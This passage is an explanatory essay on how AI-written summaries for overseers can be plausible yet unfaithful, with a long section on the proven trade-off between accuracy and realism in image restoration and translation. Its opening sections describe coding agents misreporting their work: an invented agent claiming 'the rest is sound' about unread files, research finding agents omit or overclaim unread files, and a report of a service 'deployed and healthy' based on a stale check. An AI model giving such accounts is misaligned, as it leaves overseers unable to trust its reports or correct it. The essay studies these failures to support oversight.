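# Plausibility and faithfulness in AI summaries written for human overseers

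## What overseers read, and two ways to judge it

People who supervise AI systems increasingly work from text that an AI has written for them. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, ends its task with a message describing what it did. Other models summarize long documents or briefly explain why a model gave its answer. The reader usually has to make a decision, such as whether to accept a change to a program, and seldom looks at the underlying material. A reader can judge the text by its faithfulness, meaning whether the underlying material supports it, or by its plausibility, meaning how acceptable it seems to someone who has not looked at that material.

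### A review of fifteen files

In an invented example, a manager asks an agent to review the 15 files of a billing program and recommend whether to ship it. The agent opens 11 of them and finds a rounding error in one. It then writes a clear, confident page saying that it has reviewed the program, that the rounding error needs a one-line fix, that the rest is sound, and that the program should ship after the fix. The manager has ten minutes to accept or reject the recommendation.

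The *source record* is the material that a summary describes, here the files and the log of the agent's commands. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source record supports every claim in the summary. The record does not support the claim "The rest is sound", because the agent never opened four of the files. *Completeness* is the degree to which the summary includes what the overseer's decision depends on. A faithful summary can still be incomplete. If the agent had reported only the rounding error, the record would have supported the whole summary, but the manager would still not have known about the four files. *Plausibility* is how acceptable the summary seems to a reader who has not checked the record, and here it is high. The summary lacks an *abstention*, a statement that the record does not settle some point. For example, the agent could have written that it had not read four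 of the files and had no opinion on them. The *oversight channel* is the route by which evidence about an AI system's conduct reaches the person who must judge it. Here it consists entirely of a one-page summary written by the agent whose work is being judged.

The case is realistic. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents similar file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service, and made sure that all the files fitted into each model's working memory. They classified the runs with unread files by what the agent told the user: an *admission* if it disclosed the gap, an *omission* if it didn't mention the gap, and an *overclaim* if it explicitly and falsely claimed full coverage. Agents left at least one file unopened in about two-thirds of runs, and four-fifths of those runs ended in omission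 or overclaim. The invented agent, which wrote only that it had "reviewed the program", would probably count as an omission. If it had written "all 15 files", it would have made an overclaim. The classification depends only on whether the agent did the work it reported, so it can be applied without a theory of the agent's intentions.

### Why the manager does not read the log

The manager is free to open the log. But in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. Afterwards they skimmed change summaries, test results and the plan the agent had stated at the start. This is partly because there is so much to read. In the developer sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed in *Plans They Abandon,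 Reports They Author*, the median session ran to 59 actions and the median closing report contained four claims. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises professional evaluators to sample transcripts, because reading every one in a large dataset is impractical. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that this is more than human referees can read in any reasonable time.

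Some overseers also lack the expertise to check a model's work, and more time would not fix that. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another, faced with an unfamiliar library, said, "I usually will have to trust the model." Lack of time is the most ordinary reason for not checking, and a third developer found that criticising every step does not scale for someone who has to move fast. A different developer, however, reads and approves every line of code that goes into a larger system. The researchers interviewed 17 people, 12 of them at their own company, so the interviews explain why overseers rely on summaries but cannot show what share do. They also suggest a difficulty for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires meaningful human control over high-risk systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues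 observe that such rules rest on the assumption that oversight is feasible but do not specify what it looks like.

Someone therefore has to condense the log. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) argues this for agent-written code, and adds that the condensed version must separate what the agent claims from what its tools recorded. If the manager gives the job to a second model, they will still be reading an AI summary. *Transect* (2026) warns that AI scanners of long transcripts can themselves overstate their confidence and hide uncertainty.

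### Faithful is not the same as true

Suppose one of the 15 files is a description of the program that is a year out of date and lists a refund feature that has since been removed. A summary that says the program has a refund feature is faithful to the file but false. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of the reverse. A source text says Google was founded in 2001, and a model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text.

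In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished a news summary's faithfulness to its source from its "factuality", or agreement with the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that some researchers treated the source document itself as the "fact", which erases the distinction, and follows Maynez and colleagues in keeping it. An overseer who checks a summary against its record can establish whether the summary is faithful, but not whether the record is right.

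Maynez and colleagues call unfaithful claims *intrinsic* hallucinations if they contradict the source and *extrinsic* if they add something the source does not support. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) states this distinction as logical conditions on a sentence *s*, a document *D* and outside knowledge *E*, and adds a class for borderline cases.

| Class | Condition | Example |
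|---|---|---|
| Supported | *D* implies *s* | An article reports that officials opened a jet's flight recorder in Moscow on Friday, and the summary repeats it |
| Contradicting | *D* implies that *s* is false | The article has José Aldo making his eighth title defence; the summary gives it to Conor McGregor |
| Fabricated | *D* implies neither *s* nor its opposite, and *D* with *E* does not imply *s* | The article's record is five holes-in-one in a day; the summary has one golfer tying it with two |
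| Out-dependent | *D* alone does not imply *s*, but *D* with *E* does | The article mentions Jack Nicklaus's green jackets; the summary mentions Masters titles |

The scheme assumes that *D* and *E* never conflict, so it sets aside the out-of-date refund file.

Additions seem to be by far the more common failure. In a test of book-length summaries, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) classified 95% of faithfulness errors as additions and 5% as misrepresentations of the source. Additions are probably also harder to catch, because the reader has to check that nothing in the source supports them, whereas a single conflicting passage is enough to reveal a contradiction.

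Maynez and colleagues thought that a true addition should not count as an error. One article they studied, on the London mayoral election, never gave the year, but the journalist who wrote the original summary supplied "2016", and so did a model. Such an addition is harmless in journalism, even helpful, but it suits oversight much less well. If the four unread billing files happen to be sound, then "the rest is sound" is true and the manager is not harmed this time. But the agent had no grounds for the sentence and could just as easily have written it if all four files were broken.

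The risk depends partly on how a system builds its summary. An *extractive* summary copies sentences from the source, so the source supports each one word for word, but a bad selection can still leave out what matters or strip a sentence of its context. An *abstractive* summary puts the content into new words. Nearly all agents' reports have to be abstractive, because a log of commands contains no sentences worth copying.

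### Documents, logs and the inside of a model

The manager's page might contain three sentences that look alike but must be checked against different sources. "The invoice file rounds before it adds tax" is a claim about a document, and anyone who can read code can open the file and check. "I ran the test suite" is a claim about actions, which the log records. "I recommend shipping because the error is small" is a claim about the computation inside the model that produced the recommendation.

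Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that the great advantage of a log is that the software around the agent records each action as it happens, and the agent does not compose the record. If an article does not mention a year, the year remains open, but if a complete log shows no command that opened file 12, the agent did not open the file, and the claim to have read it is false. This inference requires a complete log. Where the log has gaps, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond the records, since a lack of support does not make a claim untrue.

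Logs are also difficult to check reports against because a claim about work applies to a particular version at a particular moment. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent reported a production service "deployed and healthy" after sending off a fix. The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version. A checker who asked only whether the log contained a successful health check would have passed the report. Eigner and colleagues make the general point about mathematics and statistics, where a passing check confirms what the software checked, which may differ from what the author claimed.

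The third kind of record, the model's internal computation, is the hardest to use because it consists of numbers that nobody can simply read. To check whether a verbal account of it is accurate, a person has to change something and see whether the model behaves as the account predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which examines written descriptions of a model's internal state, repeats a test from earlier work: if a method produces the same explanation after someone randomises the model's weights, it was explaining nothing about the model.

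So a low error rate on one kind of record is weak evidence of accuracy on another. A model that summarises news articles with almost no errors can restate a text it is given. That is little reason to believe its account of which files it opened an hour ago, and even less reason to believe its account of why it reached a conclusion.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Researchers who study explanations of AI models have dealt with this gap the longest. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful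 explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, since a visibly poor one would at least put the judge on guard.

In one of their thought experiments, a system highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions, even though the highlights are wholly unfaithful. Better decisions therefore do not prove that an explanation is accurate, and an experiment that measures only how well readers perform with a summary does not measure the summary's faithfulness.

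Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness tests should not rely on human judgement, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. This is right for a model's internals but not for documents and logs, which a patient person can read and compare with the summary line by line. Their other main proposal was that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness. They called strict, all-or-nothing faithfulness a "unicorn", since any explanation simpler than the model loses information. This proposal also applies to summaries, which lose information by design.

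### Sounding human and winning approval

Plausibility covers two properties that are easily confused. *Naturalness* is how closely a system's outputs, taken together, match the statistics of ordinary human-written text. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) define a translation system as perfectly natural if no observer can reliably tell its outputs from ordinary text in the target language. Naturalness is a property of the whole distribution of outputs, so no single sentence has it. It also doesn't depend on the source, so an agent that answered every request with a random page from an archive of real code reviews would be perfectly natural, even though its answers would be useless.

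*Persuasiveness* is how likely a text is to win a reader's approval or belief, whether or not the text is true. It depends on both the text and the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg note that some authors use the word for plausibility as a whole, but there is good reason to keep naturalness separate, because people often write briefly, informally and incompletely, yet may still prefer an assistant that is patient and thorough.

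Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, proved that the two targets differ. *Preference training* moves a model towards outputs that raters prefer, usually with a penalty for straying from where the model started. Suppose it starts by writing exactly as people do, giving each response *y* the probability *H(y)*. The best model under the training objective then has the distribution

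*P(y) = H(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z*

where *r(y)* is the raters' reward for *y*, *β* sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. *P* equals *H* only if raters reward every human response equally. Say that people end a work report tersely 70% of the time and warmly 30% of the time, and that the raters' taste for warmth makes the exponential factor three times as large for warm endings. The trained model will end warmly about 56% of the time. It pleases more and resembles people less.

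A model that starts out writing unlike humans could in principle move closer to them, but only if the raters' rewards happened to capture exactly that difference. Yuan and colleagues looked for this in three preference datasets. Their scores distinguished human-written from machine-written responses in essentially every pair, but among responses of similar length, the same scores predicted raters' preferences no better than chance, or worse. The result concerns answers to general questions and doesn't address truth, since a more persuasive text may be more or less faithful.

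The distinction matters because the mathematical result concerns naturalness, while the worry is that a summary will persuade its reader. Researchers have proved that an image restoration system working from degraded input cannot in general be both as realistic and as accurate as possible, and realism there corresponds to naturalness in a summary. The manager with ten minutes has little reason to care whether the page resembles the average human code review.

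Can a summary written for an overseer be both as faithful as its record allows and as plausible as its reader would like, or does improving one worsen the other? A proof could answer this for naturalness if its assumptions hold for text. For persuasiveness, the evidence has to be empirical, and the most direct evidence comes from experiments that train models for approval and measure the effect on faithfulness. Checks against documents and logs can show how often summaries are wrong, but not why. Experiments on readers can test whether they notice the errors, and court cases and incidents in deployed systems show some of the consequences when they don't. Trials of other reporting formats help show how much of the problem comes from asking for fluent prose.

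## The proof that realistic image restoration costs accuracy

The proof comes from image restoration, the repair of pictures that are blurred, noisy or too small. Engineers had noticed that the programs with the lowest measured error often produced smeared-looking pictures, while programs with crisp, lifelike output had higher error. They usually blamed the error measures and looked for better ones. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that no error measure removes the conflict in general. Their argument uses probability and nothing specific to pictures, so it may also apply to other kinds of output. Flamich and colleagues have since extended it to translation.

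### Originals, observations and reconstructions

An original *X*, say a sharp photograph, comes from the distribution *p* of natural photographs. Some process degrades it into an observation *Y*, say a thumbnail a quarter as wide. A restoration program receives only *Y* and produces a reconstruction *X̂*. The program may use random numbers, so the same thumbnail can yield different reconstructions on different runs, but it has no other information about the original, so *X* and *X̂* are independent given *Y*.

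*Distortion* is the average error between original and reconstruction, *E[Δ(X, X̂)]*, where *Δ* is any measure that is never negative and equals zero when the two are identical. The most common choice is the squared difference.

*Perceptual quality* ignores the original. Let *q* be the distribution of everything the program outputs across many inputs. Blau and Michaeli measure perceptual quality by a distance *d(p, q)* between the two distributions, so a lower number means more realistic output. They motivate the definition with a test in which an observer sees either a real photograph or a restored one, with equal chance, and has to tell which it is. The best possible observer succeeds with probability

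*½ + ½ · TV(p, q)*

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that *p* and *q* give to each possible image. At a distance of 0 the observer can only toss a coin, and at 1 the observer is always right. As with naturalness in text, a program can score perfectly while being useless: it only has to ignore the thumbnail and return a random real photograph.

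The degradation also has to be *non-invertible*, meaning that several originals remain possible given *Y*. Turning a photograph upside down is invertible, so a program can recover *X* exactly, with zero distortion and perfect realism, and there is no conflict between the two. Shrinking a photograph is non-invertible because many photographs shrink to the same thumbnail.

### Two sensible guesses with unrealistic results

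In their simplest example, Blau and Michaeli replace the photograph with a single number, *X*, which is −1, 0 or 1. A program observes *Y*, which is *X* plus random noise from a bell curve with variance 1, and has to reconstruct *X*. They leave the probabilities of the three values open; suppose that they are 40%, 20% and 40%. If the program observes *Y* = 0.5, Bayes' rule multiplies each value's probability by *exp(−(Y − X)²/2)* and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives 19.7% for −1, 26.8% for 0 and 53.5% for 1.

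The guess with the lowest squared error is the average of the three values weighted by these probabilities, which is about 0.34, a value *X* never takes. For other observations too, this average lies between −1 and 1 and is almost never a value that *X* can take, so an observer could tell the restored numbers from real ones. Likewise, the average of all the sharp photographs that fit a thumbnail is blurry, because their edges fall in slightly different places.

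The program could instead answer with the most likely value, here 1, which minimises the chance of being wrong. Each answer is then a value *X* can take, but the answers are still distributed differently from the originals. With these probabilities, the most likely value is 1 whenever *Y* is positive and −1 whenever *Y* is negative, so the program never answers 0, although a fifth of the originals are 0. The total variation distance is 0.2, and the best observer, who calls every 0 real and everything else restored, is right 60% of the time.

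Blau and Michaeli repeated the exercise with noisy pictures, about one in eleven of which was originally blank, while the rest showed handwritten digits. The average guess produced blurry digits. The most likely guess produced more blanks as the noise increased. The probability of a digit was split among 54,000 different pictures, so under heavy noise the blank was more likely than any one of them, even though most of the originals were digits.

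*Posterior sampling* avoids both failures. The program picks at random among the possible originals, according to their probabilities given the observation. For *Y* = 0.5 it returns 1 in 53.5% of runs, 0 in 26.8% and −1 in 19.7%. Over all observations, its outputs contain −1, 0 and 1 in the same proportions as the originals, so its perceptual quality is perfect. Its error is higher because it often picks a less likely value.

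A better-chosen error measure can make the most accurate program realistic as well in particular cases. If *X* is −1 or 1 with equal chance, the most likely guess also gives each value half the time. But this match is a coincidence, because if 1 occurs 60% of the time, the most likely guess gives it about 62% of the time. Blau and Michaeli proved that such matches are fragile in general, and their proof runs roughly as follows.

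The best reconstruction of an observation depends on which originals could have produced it and how probable each is, not on how often the observation occurs. Suppose some observations become more common while the possible originals behind each one, and their probabilities, stay the same. Both *p* and *q* shift, and they continue to match under every such change only if the program's answers to each observation have the same distribution as the originals behind it, which is posterior sampling. But a program that minimises error can spread its answers over several values only if those values tie for the lowest expected error, and always choosing one of them would then do equally well. Posterior sampling therefore cannot be the single best program, and where several programs tie for best, at least one gets the distribution wrong. Minimising a chosen error measure therefore does not guarantee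 realism from one task to the next.

### The trade-off curve

To describe the whole range between accuracy and realism, Blau and Michaeli define the function

*P(D) = min d(p, q), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D*

where the minimum runs over every possible program that works from *Y* alone. In words, *P(D)* is the best realism available to someone who will tolerate an average error of *D*.

The function never increases as the allowed error grows. A higher error limit allows every program that a lower limit allows, and perhaps some others, so the most realistic program allowed cannot be less realistic than before. This is true of any distance and any error measure, but it does not by itself show a conflict, since a curve that was zero everywhere would also never increase. The conflict comes from the result above that the curve generally starts above zero at the lowest achievable error.

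The function is also convex, meaning that its curve never rises above the straight line joining two of its points, provided that the distance *d* is convex in *q*, as total variation and most other common distances are. If a coin toss decides which of two programs on the curve restores each image, the average error is halfway between the errors of the two programs. The outputs are an equal mixture of theirs, and because *d* is convex, the mixture's distance from *p* is at most the average of their distances. The best program with that average error is at least as close to *p* as the mixture.

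The trade-off is harshest at its two ends because the curve is convex. A program already close to the lowest possible error loses a lot of realism for any further gain in accuracy, and one whose output is already nearly indistinguishable from reality loses a lot of accuracy for the last bit of realism.

Blau and Michaeli traced such a curve by training programs to clean up noisy digits, using an objective that added the squared error to a penalty for unrealistic output. As they increased the weight on the penalty, the restored digits went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. One of the trained programs had the same error as the most likely guess but far better realism, so the most likely guess was not on the curve.

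### A worked example with bell curves

Suppose *X* is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and *Y* is *X* plus independent noise drawn from the same curve. *Y* then has variance 2, half from *X* and half from the noise.

The most accurate program halves the observation. Its error, *X − Y/2*, is half the difference between the signal and the noise and has an average square of 0.5. But its outputs have a variance of only 0.5, compared with 1 for real values, so they cluster too close to zero, which is the equivalent of blur in an image.

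A program that multiplies *Y* by some other number *a* has a squared error of *1 − 2a + 2a²* and an output variance of *2a²*. Perfect realism requires a variance of 1, so *a* must be 1/√2, or about 0.707, and the squared error is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Posterior sampling is just as realistic but much less accurate. Given *Y*, the possible originals have mean *Y/2* and variance 0.5. That variance is unavoidable error, and the random draw adds another 0.5, for a total of 1.0, the same error as a program that ignored *Y* and always answered zero.

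So far this only compares a few rules, and some more elaborate program might be perfectly realistic with an error below 0.586. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, settled the point with an exact formula for the curve. It applies to squared error when the Wasserstein-2 distance measures realism. That distance is, roughly, how far one has to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other, using the cheapest arrangement and taking the root of the average squared move. The lowest error at a given distance *P* from reality is

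*D(P) = D\* + (P\* − P)²*

for *P* up to *P\**, and *D\** beyond that. *D\** is the error of the most accurate program and *P\** is that program's distance from reality. For two bell curves with the same mean, the distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so *P\** is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293. Its square is 0.086, and adding it to 0.5 gives 0.586. Multiplying by 0.707 is therefore the best that any perfectly realistic program can do here.

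| Rule | Variance of outputs | Distance from reality | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve *Y* | 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.5 |
| Multiply *Y* by 0.604 | 0.729 | 0.146 | 0.521 |
| Multiply *Y* by 0.707 | 1 | 0 | 0.586 |
| Sample from the posterior | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ignore *Y* and draw a random real value | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |

The formula is a parabola for every distribution, not only for bell curves. Closing half of the gap to full realism adds only a quarter of the extra error that full realism requires, as the second row shows. Freirich and colleagues also proved that a weighted average of the outputs of the two optimal programs at the ends of the curve is optimal for the points between, so nobody needs to train a new program for each point. The 0.604 in the table, for example, is the average of 0.5 and 0.707.

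Even the best observer can tell a single halved number from a real value only about 58% of the time. But an image contains many numbers, and small discrepancies add up. With 100 independent halved numbers, an observer who only summed their squares would be right about 99% of the time. This is probably why people spot blur so easily even though each pixel is plausible on its own.

### The limit of a factor of two

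For squared error, Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism never requires more than double the lowest possible error. Once *Y* is known, the original and a posterior sample are two independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice the distribution's variance, and that variance is the error from guessing the distribution's mean, which is the lowest possible error. Posterior sampling therefore has double the minimum error. Since it is perfectly realistic, the best perfectly realistic program does at least as well. Engineers usually state image error on a logarithmic scale, where doubling it adds 10 · log₁₀ 2, or about 3 decibels. Blau and Michaeli observed that the most realistic programs for enlarging photographs at the time came close to this full 3-decibel increase.

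Freirich and colleagues showed that posterior sampling often produces more error than perfect realism requires. It has the lowest error of any perfectly realistic method when the signal divides neatly into parts that *Y* determines completely and parts about which *Y* gives no information. Usually *Y* gives partial information about every part, as in the bell-curve example, and then another program can be just as realistic with less error.

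The accuracy lost also depends on how much of the output has to look real. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, review the same problem for compression, where an engineer designs the degradation as well as the restoration. Their formulas cover a sequence of bell-curve values stored at half a bit each. The lowest possible error is 0.5. It rises to 0.586 if each reconstructed value has to follow the right distribution on its own, and to 1.0 if the sequence as a whole has to and the two ends of the system share no random numbers. In the last case the error is exactly twice the minimum, and posterior sampling is the best method.

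### Realism with the observation in view

In Blau and Michaeli's test, the observer sees only the reconstruction. A stricter test would also show the degraded image. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff Based on the Conditional-Distribution Perception Measure* (2024) calls the first standard marginal and the second conditional. Conditional realism compares the originals that could have produced each degraded image with the reconstructions the program makes from it.

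Only posterior sampling is perfect by the conditional standard. In the bell-curve example, the rule that multiplies by 0.707 fails completely because it always gives 1.41 when *Y* is 2, whereas the originals behind that observation are scattered around 1. An observer who sees both *Y* and the output can recognise the fixed rule every time.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, used the conditional standard to prove a trade-off between realism and uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by the *entropy power* of the error given the observation,

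*N = exp(2h/n) / (2πe)*

where *h* is the entropy of the error, a measure of how widely it is scattered, and *n* is the number of dimensions, such as pixels. For a single bell-curve variable, *N* is just the variance. The *inherent uncertainty* of a task is the entropy power of the original itself given the observation, 0.5 in the worked example. No program can go below it.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable uncertainty is at least the inherent uncertainty times a factor that grows from 1, when realism does not matter, to 2, when it is perfect. The doubling happens for much the same reason as before. The error of a posterior sample is the difference between two independent draws, and by a standard inequality the entropy power of that difference is at least the sum of the draws' separate entropy powers. For bell curves the doubling is exact, and the worked example again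 gives 1.0.

Uncertainty in this sense differs from error. A program that answered 17 to every observation would have the lowest possible uncertainty, 0.5, because its error is only the original shifted by a constant, but its squared error would be 290. Cohen and colleagues proved that for programs without systematic bias, the squared error per dimension is at least as large as the uncertainty. They also use "uncertainty" and "hallucination" almost interchangeably, which seems too loose. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines hallucinated content more narrowly, as meaningful-looking detail that the restoration introduced and the measurement does not justify. By that definition, blur is an error but not a hallucination, because it adds no detail. The same paper points out that the usual scores for error and realism do not directly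 test whether visible details match the original.

With the allowed divergence between reconstructions and possible originals fixed at 1, the formula gives a factor of 1.04 for one dimension, 1.75 for 100 and 1.97 for 10,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is more severe for large images, where a slight gain in realism can bring a steep rise in uncertainty. Part of this effect, however, comes from holding the total divergence fixed. Divergence adds up over independent pixels, so a total of 1 is a far stricter limit per pixel for 10,000 pixels than for one. If the allowed total grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the factor stays the same.

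Cohen and colleagues also ran experiments on two tasks. In super-resolution, a range of programs enlarged photographs that had been reduced fourfold. In inpainting, diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, filled in missing regions. No program combined low uncertainty with high realism on either task. Among the programs closest to doing so, modest gains in realism came with large increases in uncertainty, and higher uncertainty went with higher distortion.

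These experiments support the general pattern better than the factor of two. Nobody can reliably estimate the entropy of whole images, so Cohen and colleagues used an upper bound calculated from the covariance of the errors. They scored realism with automatic measures of picture quality, which are closer to the marginal standard than to the conditional one in the theorem. They found the same pattern when they estimated entropy and divergence directly on 9×9-pixel patches.

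A related limit depends on the distances between possible originals rather than on probabilities. Suppose two realistic originals fit the same measurement and differ by 10 units. Any single answer is then at least 5 units away from one of them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) extends this observation to programs whose reconstructions are realistic, fit the measurement and hardly vary from run to run. Every such program will insert false details into its reconstruction of some original, up to about half as large as the widest difference among the originals that fit. In medical scans such details can resemble disease. Removing this limit takes a more informative measurement rather than a better program.

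### Decisions based on a restored signal

People often restore a signal to decide something, such as which letters are on a number plate. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, added the error rate of that decision as a third axis. They define *C(D, P)* as the lowest error rate a classifier can achieve on restored signals when distortion may not exceed *D* and the distance from reality may not exceed *P*. Tightening either limit can never lower this error rate. They proved this both for a classifier fixed in advance and for one that adapts optimally to the restored signals, and for the fixed classifier they also proved that the function is convex. As with *P(D)*, monotonicity does not show how much the error rate rises in a given case, or whether it rises at all.

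Their other result, which is more useful in practice, is that the best possible decision from a restored signal is never better than the best possible decision from the degraded signal. This is because processing *Y* can preserve or destroy information about *X* but cannot add any. Suppose someone in the bell-curve example has to decide whether *X* is positive. If they go by the sign of *Y*, they are wrong 25% of the time. Multiplying *Y* by 0.5 or 0.707 doesn't change its sign, so the error rate stays at 25%. If they go by the sign of a posterior sample instead, the error rate rises to 33%. The posterior sample and 0.707*Y* are equally realistic by Blau and Michaeli's measure, but the posterior sample leads to more wrong decisions.

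Restoration can still help a decision-maker who is not ideal. Liu and colleagues recommend classifying the degraded signal directly if the degradation is known. If not, they recommend using a classifier trained on clean originals and choosing the restoration method partly by how well that classifier performs.

Realism sometimes helps when a fixed rule is applied to the reconstructions. Suppose a rule flags every value further than 1 from zero. It flags about 32% of real originals but only 16% of the most accurate reconstructions, because maximizing accuracy pulls values towards zero. The rule flags the reconstructions scaled by 0.707 at the right rate, though it doesn't always flag the right cases. Someone who mainly wants to avoid missing extreme values might reasonably prefer them.

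### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that a limit exists, but its severity depends on how much information the degradation destroyed. Freirich and colleagues' formula shows this when the noise in the bell-curve example varies.

| Variance of the noise | Lowest squared error | Lowest error with perfect realism | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.586 | 17% |
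| 9 | 0.9 | 1.37 | 52% |

With little noise, making the restoration realistic adds a small but negligible error. As the noise overwhelms the signal, the extra error approaches 100%, so the total error nearly doubles. Whether the trade-off matters in a given task therefore depends on how much of the original the observation leaves undetermined.

It is also unclear whether any given system is near the limit. Blau and Michaeli compared the error and realism of 16 programs that enlarge photographs and found none that did well on both. Among the programs that came closest, those with less error were less realistic. Among the rest, error and realism could improve together. Freirich and colleagues later took a weighted average of the outputs of one accurate program and one realistic program. With the right weights, the result had almost the same error as the output of SRGAN, a well-known program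 designed for realism, and was more realistic. SRGAN therefore had room to improve without giving up accuracy.

Newer systems keep finding such room. *Residual Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) reports a method that beat a rival on both distortion and a perceptual score, even though the rival's designers had optimised for that score. The perceptual score compares each reconstruction with its original and so partly measures distortion, which makes this evidence somewhat weaker.

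For real photographs, nobody knows exactly where the limit lies. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, built a single model with a control that moves it from accurate to realistic output. They proved that it follows the optimal curve only for simple bell-curve data, and for photographs they only observed similar behaviour. An inaccurate system may simply be poorly engineered, so the trade-off cannot explain its errors unless someone shows that the system operates close to the limit.

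The mathematics involves neither intent nor persuasion. Posterior sampling invents detail because it draws from the images that are still possible, whether or not anyone wants to mislead the viewer. The observer in Blau and Michaeli's test is an ideal detector that knows both distributions perfectly and only has to tell real images from restored ones. Winning a viewer's approval is a different target, as Yuan and colleagues showed for text, and these theorems do not determine how much accuracy a system would lose by pursuing it.

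## Whether the proof applies to written summaries

The closest proved result for text concerns translation. Flamich and colleagues adapted the argument about images to show that a translation system generally cannot maximize both accuracy and naturalness. Whether the same holds for a report to an overseer depends on what the writer knows and what the reader expects.

### The trade-off in translation

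A translation system receives a source text *x* and writes a candidate translation *c*. An error measure *Δ(x, r, c)* compares the candidate with the source, with a professional's reference translation *r*, or with both. The system's accuracy is its average error with the sign reversed. Its naturalness is

*N = −D(Q, R)*

where *Q* is the distribution of everything the system writes, *R* is the distribution of ordinary text in the target language, and *D* is a distance that equals zero only when the two are the same. Perfect naturalness is therefore 0. The function

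*A(N) = max −E[Δ(x, r, c)], subject to −D(Q, R) ≥ N*

gives the best accuracy available to any system with a naturalness of at least *N*.

Flamich and colleagues proved that *A(N)* never rises as *N* rises, and that it is concave if *D* is convex in *Q*. The proofs mirror those for restoration, and here too a separate argument is needed to show that accuracy and naturalness conflict. The most accurate system under a given error measure is perfectly natural only if its output distribution equals *R* exactly. If *R* were defined to match that distribution, the standard for natural English would depend on the language being translated, and the same English could be natural as a translation from German but unnatural as a translation from Japanese. Flamich and colleagues reject this as absurd. If *R* has to be fixed without regard to the source, an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence.

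Flamich and colleagues give the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The natural English translation, "My teacher is nice", loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. The natural version is incomplete rather than false, and in a longer text the translator could supply the missing fact with a "she" in the next sentence. Flamich and colleagues expect a mild trade-off between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and a harsher one between distant languages such as German and Japanese.

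Flamich and colleagues tested the theory on data from WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition. For each English sentence in a test set, a language model wrote 1,024 German translations. They scored accuracy with two standard measures and naturalness by the average log-probability that a second language model gave to each word or word fragment. They then picked the candidate with the highest weighted sum of accuracy and naturalness, for many different weightings. The resulting curve of accuracy against naturalness fell and was concave, as predicted, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because this selection method always produces a curve of that shape. The experiment does show that the most accurate candidates and the most natural ones were often different sentences.

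The competition's human ratings are more informative. Among the weaker systems, the more accurate ones were generally also more fluent, but among the best systems, the more accurate ones tended to be less fluent, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. Unbabel's system, which the company had tuned to one of the automatic accuracy measures, led on the automatic scores, but human raters preferred other systems. Different developers built these systems, so other differences between them may also have contributed to these results.

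### Natural compared with what?

A standard that ignores the source is reasonable for translation but can fail badly for reports. Suppose 10% of the code reviews in an archive mention a security flaw, but only 2% of the programs that an agent reviews contain one. A perfectly faithful agent mentions a flaw in 2% of its reviews, so an observer who compares them with the archive can tell the two apart. Even with complete information about every program, the agent could match the archive only by inventing flaws in another 8% of its reviews. Matching the archive conflicts with faithfulness here because the archive is a badly chosen standard.

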